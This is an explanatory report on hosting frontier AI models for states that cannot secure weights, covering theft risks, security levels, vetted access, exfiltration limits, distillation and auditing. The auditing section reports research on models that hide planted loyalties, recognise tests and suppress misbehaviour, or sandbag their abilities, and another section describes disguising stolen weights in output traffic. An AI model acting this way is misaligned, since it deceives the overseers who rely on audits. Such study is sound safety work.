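# Shared secure hosting of frontier AI models for states that cannot secure them

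## Why would a state use a frontier model it cannot hold securely?

In shared secure hosting of frontier AI models, one party, the host, keeps a model in a heavily guarded facility and runs it for others, who send requests and receive answers remotely. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. The host may be the model's developer, an allied government, a group of states or an international body. The users are states whose ministries, armed forces and firms want to use the model but that have no safe place to keep it.

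The most pressing reason for a government to want a frontier model is cyber defence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. It cites a July 2026 test by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, in which the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, broke all the way through a simulated corporate network in six or seven attempts out of ten. The same job would take a human expert about twenty hours. A state is badly placed if its adversaries have such models and its defenders do not, although Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the danger lies mostly ahead, since basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, argues that countries that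 fail to put AI to wide use also risk losing economic competitiveness and, in time, some of their sovereignty.

A state can have the use of a model without possessing it. Possession is where the difficulty lies.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Fine-tuning is shorter, further training that adapts a finished model to a task. It can also remove behaviour that the developer trained in, such as refusing to help with an attack.

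Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of inference (running the model). RAND (2024), an American research institute, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models that have long since been superseded. It put the cost of inference at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only the chips for inference and the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

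The theft also leaves the original in place. The thief can duplicate the stolen file at will and run it on any suitable machines. A developer can close a customer's account, or repair or withdraw a model it hosts, but it has no such control over a copy on somebody else's disks. Such leaks had already happened by 2024. RAND cited a language model from Meta in 2023 and, as a less clear case, one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both were near the front of the field at the time, and neither company could get its model back.

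Weights do have properties that help a defender. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so moving them is slow and conspicuous. They also form a single digital object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which sits in source code, messages and people's heads and can escape in a brief conversation. Most users need only a model's answers, which are tiny compared with its weights. Hosting relies on that difference in size by keeping the weights in a guarded room and letting only text in and out.

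### RAND's five security levels

How much security a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated which attackers could manage each. From this it developed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which developers and governments now use as common vocabulary. Each level is defined by the attackers a system can probably stop and a minimum set of security measures, including all those required at lower levels.

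| Level | Attackers a system at this level should stop | Main measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, sign-off by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
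| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

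At SL3, a developer must assume that the attacker already has some access, as an employee or through an employee's login. Much of the work is therefore reducing the number of people who can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts held that this number must fall to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

SL4 includes hardware protections because state agencies may know of software vulnerabilities that nobody else has discovered. One is confidential computing, which runs software in a hardware-protected area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Another is a physical cap on the rate of outgoing data. At ten kilobytes a second, one terabyte takes about three years to send, but that rate provides enough text for perhaps a few dozen people at once. At four megabytes a second, enough for a busy service, the same terabyte takes about three days. Some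 of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful, while others thought they would cripple legitimate use without stopping a thief.

SL5 assumes a far more capable attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the large developers, describes the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes a network with no outside connection, in which each enclave that holds weights sits in a single building with shielding against stray electronic signals. Staff enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs.

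In 2024 RAND wrote that "[a]chieving SL5," the top level, "is currently not possible." It expected developers to need help from the national security community, and it doubted that off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts' opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would suffice against everyone to the view that no system could much hinder a top-priority state operation.

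The scale is also mostly based on the assumption that the thief is foreign and works in secret. RAND warned that a company's weights will be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power within the country. For a user state choosing where to locate a host, this risk is separate from the building's security level.

### Where the leading developers stand in 2026

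The 2024 verdict is out of date, but the leading developers remain a long way from SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that places both companies at or just below SL3. The rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the reviews, and Anthropic objects that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 supports a similar conclusion. The company said its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and added that no frontier developer meets the bar of defending against them.

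An intruder may not need a state's resources to get a foothold. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. Stealing model weights would take more than a break-in, since the weights have defences of their own.

Money explains only part of the gap. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the *Financial Times* that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that those steps could slow the development of new models. A company racing its competitors therefore has a reason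 to put them off. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with a six-month switch-over, and stress that suitable buildings and chips take years to prepare.

A facility that only runs finished models is easier to secure than a whole company that also trains them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for a purpose-built SL5 facility of this kind and holds, in a change from RAND's 2024 position, that it could be built with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with devices that pass data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proof that critical components behave as specified. Users would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response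 and pilot projects. It calls for detailed design and prototypes as the next step. SL5 inference is therefore plausible at a small number of special sites, but it remains unproven.

### Why most states can neither train nor guard such a model

Most governments cannot train a frontier model because the computing capacity they would need is in other countries. Song and colleagues estimate that the United States has around 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, with most of the remaining 10 per cent or so in Europe. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise attribute about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power to the United States and China.

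The cost of catching up also keeps rising. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a leading model costs 2 to 3.5 times as much as one from a year earlier. Three years of growth at those rates would raise the cost from GPT-4's $78 million to between $620 million and $3.3 billion, and a state that paid for one model would have to pay more for the next. Song and colleagues conclude that frontier training is not feasible for most countries, though they advise governments to keep some domestic computing capacity for health care, core administration and national security.

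Running a model is much cheaper than training one, and many states could find the chips to run a copy if a developer gave them one. Guarding the copy is harder. The security team that RAND describes for SL4 has experience dealing with intelligence agencies and can find unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. Such people are scarce enough that the richest AI companies recruit them from American intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A finance ministry in a middle-sized country would be competing for the same staff.

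Unlike companies, governments can vet people with the full powers of the state, and they have classified buildings and secret intelligence about who is attacking whom. Thiergart and colleagues present their own vetting scheme as the closest a private firm can come to a government clearance, and leave open whether that is enough. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, find that developers face state threats beyond what any single company can handle, and call for public investment and the sharing of classified intelligence. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to developers, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. However, their diagnosis agrees with RAND's.

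Having the powers of a state does not guarantee security either. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security includes several American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme. An attacker also does not need to be rich. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Few governments could promise a developer that their copy of a model would be safe from an attacker with that budget, let alone from China or the United States.

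The developer has to consider the number of copies as well as how well each one is guarded. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the standard ways data gets stolen, and already at SL2 it treats confining the weights to a few monitored systems as critical. Suppose, for illustration, that every site has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its copy. With one site, the yearly risk of a leak is 2 per cent. With twenty sites that fail independently, it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, and even a single leak cannot be undone. A shared site would be a more tempting target than any one of the twenty, so its own risk might well exceed 2 per cent, but that risk would have to exceed about 33 per cent a year before twenty separate copies became safer.

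The case for using a model that someone else holds assumes that a state needs the best models, rather than the somewhat weaker ones anyone can download, and that somebody will pay for the guarded site. Using such a model also makes the state dependent on the host and the host's government. This dependence became clear in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models.

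### Four possible hosts

Proposals for hosted access differ mainly in who hosts the model. The developer can serve foreign governments from its home country, as it serves other customers. It can also run the model on the user state's territory while the developer or a partner cloud company keeps control of the weights. An allied government or a consortium of states could hold a model for its partners, either under licence from a developer or because the consortium's members trained it together. States could also entrust the weights to an international body. The table gives the usual form of each arrangement. In all four, the user state's own law also governs what its officials and firms do with the model's answers.

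| Host | Who holds the weights | Who operates the machines | Whose law applies to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer abroad | The developer | The developer or its cloud company | That of the developer's home state |
| Developer in the user's country | The developer or its cloud company | The same company, on the user state's territory | The user state's law for the site; the home state's law for the company |
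| Ally or consortium | The allied government or the consortium | An operator that the ally or the members appoint | That of the state where the site stands, together with the agreement among the partners |
| International body | The body itself | Its staff or a contractor | The founding treaty and an agreement with the state where the site stands |

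## How does remote use work when the weights stay with a host?

A request takes much the same route whichever of these hosts runs the model. Suppose an official in a finance ministry wants a frontier model to check the program that pays out tax refunds for security flaws. The official pastes the program's code into a window, adds a question and sends both. A few seconds later, the reply begins to arrive from a building that may be on another continent.

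### One request, there and back

Software on the official's computer encrypts the request before it leaves the ministry. Anyone tapping the line can tell roughly how much data was sent, and when, but cannot read it. The host can read all of it, because a model normally works only on unencrypted text. Protected hardware is an attempt to prevent the host from doing so.

A ministry's contract determines which company reads its refund code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes two ways for customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to use Anthropic's Claude models. On the Claude Platform, Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside Amazon's systems, while on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data inside its own systems.

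The host next checks who sent the request. The request carries a credential, such as the secret key for the ministry's account, and arrives from a network address at a recorded time. The host can refuse a request from an unknown account, a customer in a country it does not serve, or a customer that has used up its quota. These details reveal a lot even without the text of the request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company used them to trace a group of accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

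Classifiers then filter the request. These programs score text for signs of misuse and can block a request before the main model processes it. A request to find flaws in one's own code will usually pass, but a request for a program that exploits those flaws may be blocked, because a defender testing a repair and an attacker would phrase it the same way.

Chips that already hold the weights in memory then run inference, producing the answer one token at a time. The model may have been trained to decline some requests that the classifiers let through. Current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI shows customers only a summary of it.

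The host can log each question and answer, along with the account and the time, and keep these records for as long as the contract and the law allow. Some customers arrange for the host to keep nothing. But according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company may limit access to its most permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them. A ministry with secrets to protect might therefore have to choose between keeping its queries private and using those models.

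A second set of classifiers can check the answer before it leaves the host and cut it short. The host encrypts what remains and sends it to the ministry, which gets its list of flaws while the weights stay in the host's building. A thousand tokens take up about four kilobytes.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) named and defined this arrangement in *Structured Access*, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example. He pointed out that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, and a tool that does something when it runs. Structured access lets people use the tool while withholding the information they would need to rebuild it. He compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

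The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, which can be trained to refuse certain tasks. Others are procedures, such as vetting customers, limiting the number of requests or watching for abuse. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version of it. Without them, users could escape the use controls, for example by fine-tuning a copy to remove the refusals.

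Shevlane used a Microsoft chatbot, DialoGPT, to show why releasing part of a model does not work. The chatbot's makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Shevlane concluded that no amount of information lets a user do only beneficial things. A host, by contrast, can decide which individual uses to allow and change those decisions later.

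He also addressed the objection that this concentrates power among developers. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that releasing a model openly gives each user freedom of action but no say over what others do with it. This answer is more persuasive within one country than between countries, because a government can regulate a developer on its own soil, while a user state has little power over a foreign developer.

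One of his suggestions comes close to shared hosting. A central hub would run models for developers too small to build the infrastructure themselves, and its expert staff would decide who could use which capabilities. He had academic labs and companies in mind, and the proposals for states extend the idea to governments.

### The ladder of access

Developers now offer several grades of access. The higher ones generally give the user more and demand more in return.

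| Form of access | What the user can do | What the host requires or keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Type questions into a web page or an app | An account; the host sets the filters and the model's standing instructions |
| Programming interface (API) | Connect software to the model and send requests automatically | Payment details, usage limits and rules about permitted uses |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Supply examples from which the host trains an adapted version | The examples, which the host can inspect, and the adapted weights |
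| Research access | Test the model more deeply or study its inner workings | An agreement with named researchers; the host may run the tests itself |
| Vetted access to restricted capabilities | Use abilities that the host blocks for ordinary customers | Proof of identity, a stated purpose, secure logins and closer monitoring |

Hosted fine-tuning would let a ministry adapt a model to its own forms and vocabulary without holding the modified weights. Shevlane, writing when OpenAI was still planning to offer hosted fine-tuning for GPT-3, suggested that developers vet each proposed change for safety. He also described a procedure for research access in which an outside scientist uploads an analysis program, and the developer runs it on the model and returns only the findings.

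The terms of research access are still unsettled. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" but doesn't define it. A state that wanted its own experts to examine a hosted model would have to negotiate what they could see.

### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's vetted users

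Vetted access matters most to governments that want frontier models for cyber defence. Anthropic opened Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, mostly organisations whose software underpins the internet and other essential services. They received Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries on 2 June. Each new member had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic looked for organisations where a breach of their software could be disastrous, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

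According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings there as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 to be genuine flaws and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated.

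Repairs came much more slowly. Of 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers, 75 had been fixed by 22 May. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the gap suspicious and objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding details. Anthropic had said that most reports were still within the usual 90-day window and that volunteer maintainers had more reports than they could handle. After five months, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, could not reconcile Anthropic's published lists with the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed, though it still considered such tools very valuable for finding flaws. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the outside reviews leave little doubt that the access was useful. They also suggest that a government with access would need many engineers to act on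 what the model finds.

OpenAI set out to admit far more people through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it began in February 2026. In April it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Applicants prove their identity, and from June individuals using the most permissive models had to use phishing-resistant logins.

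OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the same model responds differently to vetted users. If an unvetted user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw, the standard model refuses and suggests safer checks. If a vetted user asks, it writes the exploit and a harmless target to test it on, but it still refuses to try the exploit on a live server. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group, builds the tool for the live server. OpenAI says this version is hardly more skilled than the standard one and mainly refuses less.

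The programme is now called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI split it into Blue and Red tiers in August. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the summer's restricted model, completed 95 per cent of advanced security requests in an internal test, against 1.5 per cent for the ordinary version. Most of that difference is probably because the restricted model is allowed to answer more requests, rather than because it is more skilled. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which announced its successor in November, does promise greater skill at finding and fixing flaws, along with training to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

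Foreign defenders may also benefit. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its vetting will not prevent all misuse.

In both programmes, the company decides who gets access. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse an applicant has after a refusal. OpenAI promises objective criteria and automated checks, which would partly answer these questions. Neither company has announced a right to admission for foreign governments or an appeal to anyone outside the company.

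### Telling use from theft by volume

The weights are so large that a host can notice theft simply by monitoring how much data leaves. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2.8 terabytes. A heavy user who receives a million tokens a day receives about 4 megabytes, and at that rate would need roughly 1,900 years to receive as much data as the weights contain. To get the weights out through that one account in a month, a thief would have to move about 93 gigabytes a day, more than 23,000 times the account's normal traffic.

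RAND's cap on outgoing data relies on this gap, but a shared site's cap has to be high enough for the combined output of all its users.

| Users receiving a million tokens a day | Combined outgoing data | Time to send 2.8 terabytes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 megabytes a day | About 1,900 years |
| 1,000 | 4 gigabytes a day | Just under 2 years |
| 10,000 | 40 gigabytes a day | 70 days |
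| 1,000,000 | 4 terabytes a day | About 17 hours |

A thief who has broken into the facility could steal the weights using only a small part of the outgoing traffic. With a million users, disguising stolen data as 1 per cent of the replies would move 40 gigabytes a day and copy all the weights in 70 days. With 1,000 users, it would take about 190 years. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve these times, with some loss of quality. Limits on outgoing data also have to be set above average traffic to cope with busy hours, which would let the thief send out more.

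A site that serves a few ministries can set a tight limit on outgoing data, but the limit must rise with each state that joins to share the cost. The host can recover some of the protection by giving each customer a separate outgoing channel with its own limit, so that a thief using one state's channel cannot draw on another state's unused allowance. It can also rerun a sample of requests to check that the model would have produced the text that was sent. Both measures depend on the thief not having taken over the machines that do the checking.

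### Distillation

A customer can also use a model's answers to train another model without access to the first model's weights. In this process, called distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to answer in the same way. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Competitors can do it too, in violation of the host's terms.

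Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports a similar but smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini.

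Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped any of this. By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which is not unusual for a business customer. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to about 64 gigabytes in total, or 2 per cent of the size of the 2.8-terabyte model.

The American government believes the practice is widespread. A White House memo in April alleged that Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies that extracted billions of tokens, and call distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. The companies spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers so that no single one would see the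 pattern.

The accusers have interests at stake, and some of their evidence is weak. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for controls on chip exports. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company linked part of the operation to Moonshot without offering hard evidence. These weaknesses mostly concern who did what and when. They cast less doubt on whether large campaigns took place, since several developers have reported them independently.

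An imitator gains less from distilling a model than from stealing its weights. Distillation produces a different model, which may copy some abilities well and others poorly. The imitator also still needs a model to start from and chips to train it on. But distillation can happen quickly. The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at most about three months before the agencies published their advisory. Anthropic also says that an imitation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so it can acquire a dangerous skill without the original's refusals to use it.

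Hosts have begun to counter distillation, partly by closing accounts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article about a report OpenAI published in November, says the company bans thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts in a week. It also describes an experiment that explains why OpenAI hides its models' reasoning. Researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on a stronger model's full reasoning and the other on only the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copy trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

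Keeping a model's reasoning hidden has become easier. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract it succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The improvement does not protect ordinary answers, which the host has to give customers for the service to be useful.

Another defence could harm honest customers. The three agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so the imitator learns less. A ministry that sends thousands of similar requests, perhaps to check every program in a tax system, could look suspicious and receive worse answers without knowing it. A state would want its contract to rule out altered answers, or at least require a warning.

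Hosting can keep the weights contained for as long as the facility's security holds, but it can only slow the spread of the model's capabilities. A shared host for governments would have some advantages over a commercial service, since it would know all its customers and would be very unlikely to admit 24,000 fake accounts. But it would struggle to distinguish a member state that was training its own model on the answers from one whose civil service used the model heavily. Courts may not help much either. LawAI, which studies AI law, doubts that trade-secret law covers ordinary answers, because anyone with an account can get them. The members' agreement would have to state what each may do with the answers it receives, and the host would need the right to inspect logs that some members would prefer it not to keep.

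## What does a user give up by not holding the weights?

The measures that protect a model's weights from theft also prevent legitimate customers from holding them. A ministry that uses a hosted model cannot retrain it freely, study its inner workings, keep it past its retirement date or run it when the connection fails. The host can also read the ministry's questions and decide which ones the model may answer. Some of these losses are minor for most governments, and a good contract can reduce others.

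### Changing the model

Whoever holds the weights can retrain the whole model on any data, as often as money and chips allow. A hosted customer usually gets an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights that the host trains on the customer's examples and attaches to the unchanged original. In late 2025, Google Cloud offered adapters for its Gemini 2.5 models, trained on up to 10 million text examples from the customer. Google recommended the method for subjects whose language differs a lot from the model's original training data. Such an adapter should be enough to teach a model a ministry's forms and terminology, but it is less likely to help the model master a language that barely appeared in its training data.

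Hosts are also offering less fine-tuning for their best models. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and in July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. In July 2026 AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic had retired from its own service in April. The other models listed were Amazon's own and Meta's downloadable Llama models.

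Hosted tuning of downloadable models is growing. In February 2026, AWS announced that customers could tune them, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the Chinese Qwen family, with a method in which the model learns from feedback on several possible answers.

Governments may be able to negotiate better terms than ordinary customers get. Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* cites Anthropic's agreement with the US Department of Defense, which provided for prototype models fine-tuned on defence data. It also raises the question of who would own a model's new abilities if Australia improved it with years of secret intelligence. Australia's classification rules would protect the original files but would not settle who controls, say, the model's new skill at identifying submarines. A contract would have to state who may use the adapted weights and when the host must delete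 them.

This loss is moderate for most ministries, because they can include instructions and documents with each request. It is more serious for a country whose language the leading models handle badly.

### Looking inside

A state may worry that a foreign model quietly favours its developer's government. Song and colleagues mention that models might be more likely to suggest insecure code to geopolitical adversaries. A user state would need to know whether it could detect such behaviour by asking the model questions.

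Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that a rigorous audit often requires more than querying the model. They distinguished four main kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, the values it computes internally as it runs, and the ability to fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

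The main argument for access to a model's internals is that outside testing can find a fault but can't establish that there is none, since nobody can try every input. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An outside tester can only collect conversations and look for signs that it does. A tester with access to the internals can check whether the user's politics leave any trace there. If not, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to them.

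Later experiments supported parts of this argument. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) often found substantial bias by intervening in models' internals where ordinary tests showed little. In an example picked for clarity, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that would not say it knew a user's gender, although its internals pointed strongly to "female". Clean results from outside testing may also be misleading, because capable models can recognise a test and suppress misbehaviour during it (*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, 2026).

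In the experiment closest to a government's worry about hidden loyalty, Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) trained three sizes of a Qwen model to encourage extreme acts, such as sabotage, that would benefit one particular politician. The models did this only with users who already held certain extreme views. They showed the behaviour in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations, and in at most 1 per cent of similar ones about other politicians. Five techniques for testing the models from the outside found nothing when the testers did not know which politician the models favoured, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When testers did know the politician, the best technique had a 17 per cent success rate.

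Checking the training data worked better. A second AI model that read samples of the data could pick out planted conversations even when they made up a small share of it, though with less precision. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, so their results don't show that holding the weights would have helped.

A broader comparison suggests that access to the model's internals might not have helped much. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each version with different tools and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58 per cent. It had a helper model write many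 varied openings, which the target model continued as raw text, outside the usual question-and-answer format. Tools that read the internals helped with some versions, but less than the best tool did. On the versions hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Testers can fail even when they have the weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), specialists could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities. Brief extra training brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, which raised false alarms.

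This loss is therefore serious for a state that distrusts the developer, but holding the weights alone would not make up for it. A developer can hand over its weights without the training data, where Lamerton and Roger had the most success. A state that holds the weights can at least verify that the file it runs is the file it tested, whereas a hosted customer normally has to trust that the host has not changed the model since the test.

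*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends outside testing as the minimum for any useful audit. Such testing examines how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. A host can add to it without releasing the weights, for example by allowing the raw-text methods that worked best in *AuditBench*, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors use a mock model to develop tests that the developer then runs on the real one. They also suggest giving auditors full access in a secure room at the developer's site, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. As a precedent, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities. A user state could ask for a similar right for its own experts, including access to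 training data.

### Keeping one version for years

Without the weights, a user can't keep a model unchanged for as long as it wants, because the host can stop running it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. But in October 2026, it gave customers three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

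| Model | Released | Shutdown | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |

At these rates, a ministry that adopted every model on its release day would have to change models two to four times in five years. Each time, it would have to repeat its safety tests and adjust its software. It would also lose any fine-tuned version, since OpenAI shuts these down along with their base models.

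When a provider retires a model, customers sometimes have no equivalent to move to. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's forum, describes a commercial service that was running on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2026. Google planned to shut that model down in June and did not yet offer fine-tuning for any successor. It later moved the date to October at the earliest. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a customer that had to keep its processing in Canada, although the recommended replacements appeared to run only in American, European or global regions. These are individual complaints, but a health ministry could easily face both problems.

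Cost is the main obstacle to keeping an old model available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of maintaining public access. The company has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after it shuts down a model. A state could therefore pay a host to reserve machines for one version for a fixed number of years.

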